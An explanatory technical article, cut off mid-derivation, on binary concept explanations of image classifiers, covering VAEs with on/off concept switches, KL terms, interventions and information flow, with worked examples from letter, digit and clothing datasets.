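# Binary concept explanations of image classifiers: switching learned parts on and off to find what causes a classification

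## What a binary concept explanation says, and the ideas it needs

A binary concept explanation accounts for an image classifier's output by listing parts that the image has and parts that it lacks. An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and returns the name of a class, such as a letter of the alphabet or a species of bird. Users can see the network's input and output, but the calculation between them uses a very large number of learned values with no obvious meaning. This makes the network a black box, and explainable AI is research into ways to give people reasons for its outputs.

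The idea of explaining image classifications with learned on/off parts comes from Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*. They trained a classifier on handwritten letters A to F and explained one of its outputs by saying that the letter is an E because it has a bottom stroke (otherwise it would be an F), has a middle stroke (otherwise it would be a C) and has no right stroke (otherwise it would be a B).

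Each remark in brackets is a prediction about what the classifier will return for a slightly different picture. If you erase the bottom stroke of the E and change nothing else, the classifier should return F. Anyone could check this with a paint program. Tran and colleagues check it with a generative model, a network that learns to draw images like those in its training set. Their model has a switch for each part, a learned variable that is 1 when the part is present and 0 when it is absent. Flipping the switch for the bottom stroke and redrawing the image produces an E without that stroke, which can then be given to the classifier.

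The generative model learns from images in which nobody has labeled the strokes, so its switches have numbers instead of names. Tran and colleagues called one of them "bottom stroke" after looking at how it changed the pictures. Each remark in brackets describes a change to only one part. If the E lost its middle stroke and gained a right stroke, most people would see a D, but the explanation doesn't cover that case.

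The paper appeared as a preprint in 2021, and Tran, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) published it under the same title in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in June 2022. Its method is the origin of the idea and a good place to see how the parts work, but it no longer represents current research. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), for example, finds concepts for each class automatically and maps where each concept appears in the image and how it contributes to the prediction.

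### What the parts have to satisfy

Tran and colleagues require parts that the generative model can express, that change the classifier's output, and that a person can understand.

To express a part, such as the middle stroke of a letter, the model must record whether the part is present separately from the stroke's length and the slant of the whole letter. Binary concepts suit features that are either present or absent, such as the stripes that distinguish a zebra from a horse. Colour and length come in degrees, and Tran, Fukuchi and colleagues conceded in a 2021 NeurIPS workshop version of their paper that binary concepts might be insufficient for them.

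The parts need to be readable because a switch can easily have a large effect on the classifier without explaining anything. For example, a switch that replaces an entire E with an A changes the output every time, but it doesn't show what made the classifier label the original image an E.

Requiring that parts change the classifier's output excludes concepts that merely accompany a class. The paper's example is sky. Many pictures of planes contain sky, so a method that collects features common to images in the class "plane" will pick it up even if the classifier doesn't use it. If the classifier doesn't use sky, and returns "plane" just as confidently for the same plane in a hangar, then "it is a plane because there is sky" is a false explanation of the classification. An engineer who believed it would wrongly expect failures in hangars, and might waste weeks collecting hangar photographs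 to prevent them.

Sky can still belong in an explanation, though, because some classifiers do depend on the background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. Only 240 of the 4,795 birds in its training set are in the "wrong" surroundings. With ordinary training on all the images, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 74.9%. When they left out the 240 exceptions, it fell to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. For a network like that, "because there is water behind it" may be the correct explanation. Common sense about birds or planes can't show whether a classifier depends on the background, so somebody has to change the background and look at the output.

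### Why a heat map does not give the sentence

The most familiar visual explanation is a saliency map, a heat map over the image in which warmer colours mark the pixels that matter more for the class. On a handwritten E, many of the warm pixels would probably lie on the strokes.

Tran and colleagues object that such a map leaves out why those pixels matter. Because the image gets only one map, a reader can't tell which pixels keep the E from being an F and which keep it from being a C. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes a related complaint about the whole family of methods, which is that a map locates the influential region but people have to guess which feature of that region influenced the classification.

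The missing right stroke fits even worse, since there is no stroke to colour in. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already worked on this problem in *Explanations based on the Missing*. They searched for a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classifier's answer, and for another whose addition would change it. They call the latter pertinent negatives, a term from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. For one handwritten 3, they found that adding a short horizontal line at the top turns the classifier's answer into 5. They ran two well-known heat-map methods, LRP and LIME, on the same image, and neither showed this.

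Explanations that list some features as present and others as absent therefore predate the method of Tran and colleagues. Dhurandhar and colleagues use sets of pixels as features and have to run a new search to find them for every image. Tran and colleagues learn a small set of parts once and use the same parts for all images, so a statement like "the bottom stroke separates E from F" can hold for more than one image.

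The objection to heat maps now needs to be narrowed. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes maps that explain why an image was classified as a Husky from contrastive maps that explain why it was classified as a Husky and not a Shih-tzu. Several contrastive methods now exist, and a contrastive map for E against F could well highlight the bottom stroke. Heat maps are also tested. Elisha and colleagues black out the highlighted pixels in steps of 10% and measure the gap between the probabilities of the two classes. But a contrastive map still lacks reusable parts that a person can name and switch between present and absent.

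### Class probabilities and latent variables

A classifier usually computes more than a single answer. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes how the last step of the network typically turns its scores into probabilities that sum to 1. For a clear E, the probabilities might be 0.90 for E, 0.07 for F and 0.03 for the other four letters together. The classifier's verdict is the class with the highest probability. The difference between the probabilities and the verdict matters for explanations, because removing a part can lower the probability of E from 0.90 to 0.55 without changing the verdict.

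A latent variable is a quantity that affects the data but was not recorded. For example, the slant of someone's handwriting affects nearly every pixel in an image of a letter, but the dataset contains only the pixels. A model that can work out a few such quantities from an image can describe it with far fewer numbers. The letter images of Tran and colleagues have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and their model describes each image with 13 latent values, three of which are on/off switches.

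### The variational autoencoder

The tool for learning latent variables here is the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. It consists of two networks. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a probability distribution over the latent variables $z$, for example "slant is about 0.8, give or take 0.1". The decoder takes a value drawn from that distribution and produces an image, the reconstruction. Both networks train together to make one number small:

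$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

Here $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution, $p(x \mid z)$ is the decoder's, and $p(z)$ is the prior, a simple distribution that the designer fixes in advance for the latent variables.

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, often measured by squared differences between pixels. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.9 in the original and 0.7 in the reconstruction adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the error.

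The other term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p] = \sum_z q(z)\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

The divergence is zero when $q$ and $p$ are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping them generally changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. Suppose a single switch represents the middle stroke, and the prior gives "present" and "absent" equal chances. If the encoder also gives "present" a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0. At 0.9 it is $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.53$ bits (the unit for base-2 logarithms), and if the encoder is certain, it is exactly 1 bit. For a continuous variable such as slant, if the encoder outputs a bell curve of mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ and the prior is a standard bell curve, the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2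 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2)$, which grows as $\sigma$ shrinks below 1 or $\mu$ moves away from 0.

So the encoder keeps information about the image only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the other term in the sum. The loss is this particular sum because, as Kingma and Welling show, $-\mathcal{L}(x)$ can never exceed the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the image. Lowering the loss therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for how well the model fits the data.

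The KL term also matters for switching parts on and off, because reversing a switch often gives a combination of latent values that no real image produced. Without the KL term, the encoder could map each training image to its own exact point, and the decoder might not draw anything sensible from the values in between. The KL term spreads the codes out and pulls them towards the same prior, which makes the decoder more likely to draw a plausible letter from a new combination.

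Neither term involves the classifier, so a plain VAE learns whatever helps it redraw the images. That may well be slant and width, which don't change whether a letter is an E. To find the parts that affect the classification, we need a way to state that a part changes the output and a way to measure how much.

### The do-operator

Judea Pearl's do-operator, written $do(\cdot)$, stands for an intervention, which sets a variable to a value from outside, whatever its usual causes would have made it. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which cars and bicycles often appear together in the training photographs, with a correlation of 0.8, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Among the existing photographs, it will still answer "bicycle" more often when there is a car, because more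 of those photographs contain bicycles. But editing the cars out of the bicycle pictures will hardly change its output. Comparing existing photographs uses $P(\text{bicycle} \mid \text{car})$, while editing them uses $P(\text{bicycle} \mid do(\text{car}))$.

Goyal and colleagues tested how much this matters using artificial images of a single bar, which the classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. They made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical ones green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change its prediction, so colour had zero effect under intervention. TCAV, an established method for scoring concepts which Goyal and colleagues describe as correlation-based, still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. This is a toy case, but its simplicity let them recolour the bars exactly, so there is no doubt about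 the right answer.

In the method of Tran and colleagues, the intervention $do(\gamma = 0)$ means setting the switch $\gamma$ to 0, regardless of the value the encoder gave it, and decoding again with the other latent values unchanged.

### Entropy and mutual information

How much a switch matters is a question about uncertainty. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome $Y$ is:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

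A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable, $S$, reduces the entropy of another on average:

$$I(S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid S)$$

Suppose a switch is on for half of all images, and the classifier gives E a probability of 0.9 when the switch is on and 0.1 when it is off. Everything else counts as "not E". When the switch's state is unknown, the probability of E is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, so the entropy is 1 bit. When the switch is known to be on, the entropy is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47$ bits, and by symmetry it is the same when the switch is known to be off. The mutual information is therefore $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits, out of a possible 1. If the probabilities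 were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the more likely answer would still depend on the switch, but the mutual information would be only 0.03 bits.

The formula can mislead because it works the same way whether the 0.9 and 0.1 come from observation or intervention. In the coloured-bar example, if the two classes are equally large and the classifier makes no mistakes, it returns "horizontal" for 90% of the red bars and 10% of the green ones. These are the probabilities just used, so colour and classification share 0.53 bits in the original images. If we recolour the bars and take the probabilities from the results, the mutual information drops to zero. Tran and colleagues want the value that comes from intervening, so they use information flow, which is mutual information computed from $do(\cdot)$ probabilities.

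## How an image is encoded into switches and variants, and decoded

Intervening on a switch requires a generative model with switches, which Tran and colleagues build by giving a VAE three kinds of latent variables. Each binary concept $i$ has a switch $\gamma_i$ and a concept-specific variant $\alpha_i$, a continuous value for how the part looks, such as the length of a stroke. The global variants $\beta$ are continuous values for properties of the whole image, such as slant and width.

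Take a handwritten E. One encoder network, $Q^d$, takes the image and returns a probability $\pi_i$ for each switch. Suppose it returns 0.98 for the bottom stroke, 0.02 for the right stroke and 0.97 for the middle stroke. The model then draws each switch from a Bernoulli distribution, a coin toss that gives 1 with probability $\pi_i$ and 0 otherwise. The most likely result is $\gamma = (1, 0, 1)$. Another network, $Q^c$, returns a centre and a spread for every continuous variable, and the model draws those values too, for example $\alpha = (1.4, 1.1, 0.8)$. It then multiplies each switch by its variant:

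$$\psi_i = \gamma_i \cdot \alpha_i$$

For this E, $\psi = (1.4, 0, 0.8)$. The decoder reconstructs the image from $(\psi_1, \dots, \psi_M, \beta)$, where $M$ is the number of concepts. It does not receive $\gamma$ or $\alpha$ separately, so only a zero in $\psi$ indicates that a part is absent.

Flipping the switch for the bottom stroke changes $\psi$ to $(0, 0, 0.8)$. Since $\beta$ stays the same, the decoder should draw an F with the slant and width of the original E. Flipping the switch for the right stroke instead gives $(1.4, 1.1, 0.8)$, which should be a B. The original image had no right stroke, so the decoder uses the 1.1 for its shape. The encoder had already produced this value, but it was multiplied by zero while the switch was off.

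Tran and colleagues tested the model on handwritten letters (EMNIST), handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), all in grayscale and resized to 32 × 32 pixels. $K$ is the number of continuous values in each $\alpha_i$, and $L$ is the number in $\beta$.

| Dataset | Classes | $M$ | $K$ | $L$ | Values passed to the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | A, B, C, D, E, F | 3 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
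| MNIST | 1, 4, 7, 9 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | t-shirt/top, dress, coat | 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

The user has to choose the number of switches, $M$, before training. $M$ switches can form $2^M$ patterns, so they can distinguish all the classes without the continuous variables only if $2^M$ is at least the number of classes. All three experiments use the smallest $M$ that meets this condition, which gives eight patterns for six letters, four for four digits, and four for three kinds of clothing. A classifier with 1,000 classes would need at least ten switches.

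### The loss

The VAE part of the training loss has a reconstruction error and a KL term for each kind of latent variable:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}(x) = {} & -\mathbb{E}\big[\log G(x \mid \psi, \beta)\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\gamma_i \mid x)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\pi_{\mathrm{prior}})\big] \\
& + \lambda_1\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\beta \mid x)\,\|\,p(\beta)\big] + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\alpha_i \mid x)\,\|\,p(\alpha_i)\big]\Big)
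\end{aligned}
$$

Here $G$ is the decoder, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 1 in all three experiments. The full loss also contains a term that favors switches that change the classifier's output, and penalties that limit how flipping a switch changes the pixels.

The 2021 preprint prints $\mathrm{Bern}(\pi_i)$ in the term for the switches. This must be a slip, because the term would then compare the encoder's distribution with itself and always be zero. The accompanying text makes clear that the comparison is with a fixed prior $\pi_{\mathrm{prior}}$, but doesn't give its value, which anyone reproducing the method would need. With a prior of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the penalty for a switch that is certainly on rises from 1 bit to 3.3, and the penalty for one that is certainly off falls from 1 bit to 0.15, so the encoder would turn a switch on only for parts that improve the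 reconstruction a lot.

The loss also averages the KL terms over the concepts, whereas the standard VAE loss adds them up. With three concepts, this cuts their weight to a third, so $-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}$ can exceed the log-probability that the model gives to the image. This does little harm here, because nobody uses $-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}$ as a lower bound on that log-probability. But the averaging also means that the loss penalizes the encoder less for storing information in a switch or an $\alpha_i$ than in $\beta$.

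### Earlier models with many more switches

If a switch is off, $\psi_i$ is exactly 0, and if it is on, $\psi_i$ can take a range of values. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab distribution, where the spike is the probability of exactly zero and the slab is the continuous spread. Mitchell and Beauchamp introduced it in 1988 to select variables in linear regression. According to *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012), it is attractive because it models whether a latent variable is present independently of how much it contributes.

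Several groups had already put this structure into a VAE. *Variational Sparse Coding* (Tonolini, Jensen and Murray-Smith, 2019) used 60 latent variables, each with its own switch, on Fashion-MNIST. Tonolini and colleagues encoded a T-shirt and a shirt, looked for latent variables that were active for only one of the two, and switched these on and off in the T-shirt. One added long sleeves, and another added buttons and a collar. This is very close to the flips Tran and colleagues perform, but Tonolini and colleagues were not explaining a classifier.

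They also tested the model on artificial smiley faces whose true attributes they knew. A mouth, eyes, a hat and a bow tie each appeared with probability 0.5. Three to six continuous values described each attribute, for a total of 18. The prior gave each switch a 1% chance of being on. The trained model used 20 of its 60 latent variables, and these fell into fairly clean groups, one for each attribute. A standard type of VAE with 60 latent variables did not separate the attributes well.

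That works well for finding the structure of the data, but it doesn't suit explanations such as "it is an E because it has a bottom stroke". Several latent variables describe one hat, and each has its own switch, so removing the hat takes several flips. Tran and colleagues avoid this by allowing one switch to control an $\alpha_i$ with several values, although in their experiments each $\alpha_i$ has only one value.

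*PatchVAE* (Gupta, Singh and Shrivastava, 2020) gives each part a switch for every cell of a grid laid over the image, and one variable for the part's appearance, shared across the cells. Its loss is almost the same as the one above. For colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, the grid has 16 cells, so the largest model, with 64 parts, has 1,024 switches per image. The model was designed to learn features that help a network recognise objects. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its features led to 47.0% accuracy, compared with 44.5% for an ordinary VAE.

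These parts would have problems as explanations. A single part could cover things from different categories that merely looked similar or appeared in similar surroundings. When Gupta and colleagues took a part's appearance from one image and put it into another, the reconstructions got worse, which they attributed to the decoder not having been trained on that combination. Flipping a switch could also create an unfamiliar combination and make the reconstruction worse.

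Gyawali, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Disentangled Representation Learning with the Beta Bernoulli Process*, set no limit on the number of switches. In their prior, each successive feature is less likely to be on than the one before, so the number in use can grow with the complexity of the data. They too switched off single features and decoded the images again.

These models have switches but, like a plain VAE, learn without the classifier. Making a letter bolder can change more pixels than turning an F into an E, so a VAE with only a few switches may well use them to encode boldness. Tran and colleagues illustrate the problem by disabling the latent variables of Variational Sparse Coding that are most active for the letter E, and conclude that mixing binary and continuous variables isn't enough to get useful concepts. One letter is weak evidence for that conclusion. More convincingly,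 they trained their own model ten times without the reward for changing the classifier's output, keeping everything else the same, and it failed to find switches that changed the class.

Tran and colleagues also differ from Variational Sparse Coding in how they treat the variant of an absent part. Variational Sparse Coding multiplies the KL term for a slab by the probability that its switch is on. When a part is absent, neither the reconstruction error nor the KL term has much influence on its continuous value. Tran and colleagues apply the KL term for $\alpha_i$ whether or not the part is present. This pulls the $\alpha_i$ of an absent part towards the prior, so a flip that adds the part starts from a typical value, like the 1.1 for the right stroke of the E.

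### Keeping "on" away from zero

Most VAEs use a normal distribution for their continuous variables. Here, flipping a switch would then sometimes change almost nothing, because a standard normal value lies within 0.1 of zero about 8% of the time. For example, if $\alpha_i = 0.05$, then $\psi_i$ is 0.05 with the switch on and 0 with it off, and the decoder will draw almost the same picture for both.

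Ordinary sparse coding, which describes data with a few active latent variables, has a similar weakness. *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery* (2012) points out that sparse coding's prior pulls latent variables towards zero even when they are active.

Tran and colleagues solve this with what they call a shifted folded normal distribution. They draw $x$ from a normal distribution, drop its sign and add a constant:

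$$\alpha_i = |x| + \delta, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2), \qquad \delta = 0.5$$

With both steps, $\alpha_i$ is never below 0.5, so a present part's code always differs from the 0 that marks an absent part. A shift alone would not ensure this, because $x + 0.5$ can still be zero. Under the prior, where $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the average of $\alpha_i$ is about 1.3, and 95% of its values lie between 0.5 and 2.46.

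This makes it much easier for the decoder to learn to draw different pictures for 0 and 0.5, but doesn't force it to. Tran and colleagues trained the model ten times with each choice of distribution and report that the shifted folded normal clearly raised the average total transition effect, their score for how often setting the switches changes the class. They use the same distribution for $\beta$, although the gap has no purpose there because no switch multiplies $\beta$.

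The exact KL divergence between two folded normals is complicated, so Tran and colleagues replace it with the divergence between the underlying normals, $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$ and $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, which has a simple formula. They saw no harm from this in their experiments and left better methods to future work. The replacement can only err by overstating the KL term, because applying the same function to two random variables, here $|x| + \delta$, never increases the KL divergence between their distributions (the data-processing inequality).

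The size of the error follows from splitting $x$ into its size $|x|$ and its sign $s$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(|x|)\,\|\,p(|x|)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[q(s \mid |x|)\,\|\,p(s \mid |x|)\big]\Big]$$

Tran and colleagues compute the left side, but they need the divergence for $|x|$, which doesn't change when $\delta$ is added to both variables. The remaining term is the divergence due to the sign, which folding discards. This term can't be negative, which proves the inequality for this case. Under the prior, both signs are equally likely for any $|x|$, so the term is at most 1 bit per continuous value. For example, with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula for the normals gives 3.33 bits, while the exact value is 2.33 bits.

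For the letters, the excess is at most 8 bits per image: 7 for $\beta$ and 1 for the three $\alpha_i$, which the loss averages. The effect on training is smaller than this suggests. When $\mu$ is several times larger than $\sigma$, the sign is practically certain and the excess stays at 1 bit, a constant that doesn't affect which way training moves the encoder. The replacement therefore matters mainly when $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are of similar size, where it pulls $\mu$ slightly too strongly towards zero.

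### Switches that are partly on during training

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a tiny change in each learned value. This works well for a normal variable because the model can draw a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal and compute $x = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, so a small change in $\mu$ moves $x$ a little. But a switch can only be 0 or 1, so if the encoder raises its probability $\pi_i$ from 0.90 to 0.91, the switch usually comes out as 1 both times and the loss doesn't change. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which uses a spike-and-slab VAE, still lists this among the difficulties of training one, along with choosing the prior probability for the switches.

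During training, Tran and colleagues use a relaxed Bernoulli distribution from Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*. It replaces the 0 or 1 with a value in between:

$$\tilde\gamma_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(\ell_i + \log U - \log(1-U))/\tau\big)}, \qquad \ell_i = \log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i}$$

$U$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. If $\pi_i = 0.9$ and $U = 0.2$, then $\tilde\gamma_i$ is 0.69 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.4, and 0.9997 at 0.1. As the temperature approaches 0, the value approaches 0 or 1. At every temperature, the probability that $\tilde\gamma_i$ is above 0.5 is $\pi_i$, so rounding it always gives the original coin toss.

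For both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Tran and colleagues started at a temperature of 0.4 and gradually lowered it to 0.1. In testing they set it to 0, so the switches in the finished explanations are truly binary.

At a high temperature, some values of $\psi_i$ fall between 0 and 0.5, a gap that the shifted folded normal was meant to keep empty. For example, $\tilde\gamma_i = 0.25$ and $\alpha_i = 1.2$ give $\psi_i = 0.3$. Maddison and colleagues warn that a relaxed variable can carry much more information than a binary one, and that a model that relies on this extra information performs worse once the values become binary. For a switch with $\pi_i = 0.5$, 41% of the draws lie between 0.1 and 0.9 at a temperature of 0.4, compared with 11% at a temperature of 0.1.

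A low temperature makes the gradients erratic. At a temperature of 0.1, most draws are so close to 0 or 1 that they give almost no gradient, while the few near 0.5 give a gradient four times as large as they would at a temperature of 0.4. Fallah and Rozell (2022), in *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding*, criticise the relaxation in Variational Sparse Coding because it can lead to poor gradient estimates. Instead, they draw from a continuous distribution and set values below a threshold to zero. Starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training is a compromise, but it may not be necessary. Maddison and colleagues kept the temperature fixed, got their best results with 2/3 for the encoder's binary variables, and did not find that lowering it during training was important in their experiments.

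With so few switches, the relaxation may not be necessary for the reconstruction error. Maddison and colleagues say that computing the average over all the binary states exactly is always better when it is feasible. It isn't feasible with 60 switches, which have more than $10^{18}$ patterns. Three switches have only eight, so the model could decode all eight for each image and weight each error by the probability of its pattern, though this would take eight runs of the decoder instead of one. Tran and colleagues do go through every pattern, but only in the loss term that involves the classifier.

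## How training makes the switches change the class

Nothing in the VAE loss prevents the switches from encoding boldness instead of strokes. To make them affect the classifier, Tran and colleagues add another term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}(x) + \lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R(x)\big] + \lambda_{\mathrm{CE}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(X), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = -I(\gamma;Y)$$

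Here $X$ is a batch of training images, and $\mathcal{L}_R$ contains the penalties on pixel changes. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the negative of the mutual information between the switches and the classifier's output $Y$, so lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ raises the mutual information.

The weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is 50 for the letters and digits and 25 for the clothing. With natural logarithms, the mutual information for six letters is at most $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$, which lowers the loss by about 90. By comparison, the KL penalty for three switches that are certainly on or off is only 0.69 for a prior of 0.5.

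### The earlier method with continuous factors

This term comes from a method that uses continuous latent variables instead of switches. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) trained a VAE with two groups of these variables. The causal factors are meant to change the classifier's output, while the non-causal factors are meant only to help redraw the image.

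They write $\alpha$ for the causal factors and $\beta$ for the others. Tran and colleagues use $\alpha$ for a concept-specific variant, which should not change the class, and their switches $\gamma$ correspond to the causal factors. To avoid confusion, the formulas below use $c$ for the causal factors and $n$ for the non-causal ones.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say that an aspect of an image helps explain the classifier if changing only that aspect changes the output. They also require that the new combination of aspects occur naturally in the data. For example, it wouldn't help a loan applicant to hear that the bank would have approved his loan if he had made a negative number of late payments. They therefore edit images through a generative model instead of deleting pixels.

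They describe the causes with a graph in which $c$ and $n$ both have arrows to the image $x$, and $x$ has an arrow to $Y$. They chose it on three principles:

- The arrows should describe what produces what, and not merely which quantities vary together.
- $Y$ should be the classifier's output instead of the true class, because the aim is to explain the classifier, including its mistakes.
- A path of arrows should lead from $x$ to $Y$, because the classifier computes its output from the image.

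$c$ and $n$ have the same role in the graph. Only training makes them different. It finds a decoder with which $c$ changes the classifier's output and $n$ changes the image but not the output.

To measure the effect of $c$ on $Y$, they use information flow, which Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani defined in 2008:

$$I(c \to Y) = \sum_c p(c)\sum_y p(y \mid do(c))\,\log\frac{p(y \mid do(c))}{\sum_{c'}p(c')\,p(y \mid do(c'))}$$

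For continuous factors, integrals replace the sums over $c$. The inner sum is a KL divergence between the class probabilities after setting $c$ to one value and the average of those probabilities over all values. The outer sum averages this divergence over the values of $c$. Information flow is therefore zero if setting $c$ never changes the class probabilities, and large if different values of $c$ reliably produce different classes.

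O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prefer information flow to the average causal effect, which Goyal and colleagues used for their concepts, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. Suppose the classes are the digits 1, 2 and 3. If changing a factor turns every 2 into a 1 or a 3 with equal probability, the average digit is still 2, but the information flow is positive.

But information flow still averages over $n$, so if setting a factor turns slanted Es into Fs and upright Fs into Es, the two effects can cancel out. Ay and Polani also defined a version, $I(c \to Y \mid do(n))$, that fixes other variables by intervention while measuring the effect, which would detect this. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analyse it as an alternative but use the simpler version for training.

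### When information flow equals mutual information

Information flow involves interventions, while mutual information normally describes what one would observe. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the two are equal in their graph if $c$ and $n$ are independent. They use a rule of the do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for reasoning about interventions, but writing out the two probabilities shows the reason:

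$$p(y \mid do(c)) = \sum_n p(n)\,p(y \mid c, n), \qquad p(y \mid c) = \sum_n p(n \mid c)\,p(y \mid c, n)$$

Setting $c$ from outside doesn't change the distribution of $n$, $p(n)$. Observing $c$ can give us information about $n$, so the formula for observing $c$ uses $p(n \mid c)$. If $c$ and $n$ are independent, $p(n \mid c) = p(n)$ and the two formulas agree.

Colour and orientation are correlated in the red and green bars of Goyal and colleagues, so correlation and causal effect don't agree. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that mutual information generally measures correlation, and that reading it as causal depends on their modelling choices.

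### What the continuous factors achieved

Their training maximises the mutual information, which measures causal influence, plus $\lambda$ times a measure of how well the generated images match the data. A small $\lambda$ therefore favours causal influence. In their main experiments $\lambda$ is 0.05, so causal influence has 20 times the weight of the match with the data.

They also give a procedure for choosing the number of factors, which Tran and colleagues do not. The user first trains with only non-causal factors, adding more until the images stop improving. The user then converts these into causal factors one at a time until the mutual information stops rising, readjusting $\lambda$ after each step to restore the match with the data.

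For the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, this procedure gave one causal factor and seven others. The classifier was right on 99.6% of the test images. Changing the causal factor changed the classifier's output and the features that separate a 3 from an 8, but preserved slant and thickness. Changing the other factors altered the style but not the output.

The Fashion-MNIST experiment used t-shirts, dresses and coats, the same three classes that Tran and colleagues later used. The procedure selected two causal factors and four others. Information flow to the classifier's output was large for the causal factors and small for the others. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also encoded validation images, replaced one factor at a time with a random value and decoded the result. The classifier's accuracy fell considerably when they replaced a causal factor, but hardly at all when they replaced one of the others.

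These tests mainly confirm that the training worked. The causal factors had high information flow because training had maximised it, and the accuracy test used images from the same decoder. But the tests show that a VAE can separate what changes the class from what doesn't, without labels for the factors.

The method has two limits for binary explanations. A continuous factor has no value that means "absent", so it doesn't lead to statements about what an image has or lacks. Also, when Tran and colleagues applied the method to letters, changing a single factor altered several strokes.

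The other limit is that mutual information scores the causal factors as a set. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate this with a toy classifier that assigns points in a plane to a class if they pass two tests. With two causal factors and a small $\lambda$, both factors move points in the same direction, towards the region where they pass both tests. The directions differ only when $\lambda$, the weight on matching the data, is larger. A high score for the set therefore doesn't mean that every factor contributes something of its own, and the same is true of $I(\gamma;Y)$ for a set of switches.

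### Parts that occur together

Computing the mutual information requires knowing how often each pattern of switches occurs. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues took these frequencies from the VAE's prior, in which all latent variables are independent. They suggested relaxing the independence assumption in future work and expected their sampling procedure to still work. They thought it would be harder to learn how the factors cause each other.

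Tran and colleagues argue that useful parts are not independent, because they all depend on the class. Someone who writes an E draws both a bottom stroke and a middle stroke. They estimate the distribution of the switches, $p^*(\gamma)$, by averaging the encoder's output over the batch:

$$p^*(\gamma) \approx \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\prod_{i=1}^{M} q(\gamma_i \mid x)$$

For a single image, the encoder treats the switches as separate coin tosses, so their probabilities multiply. The average over images can still be correlated. Suppose there are two switches, and the encoder gives each of them a 0.9 chance of being on for half of the images and a 0.1 chance for the other half. Then

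$$p^*(1,1) = \tfrac12(0.9 \times 0.9) + \tfrac12(0.1 \times 0.1) = 0.41$$

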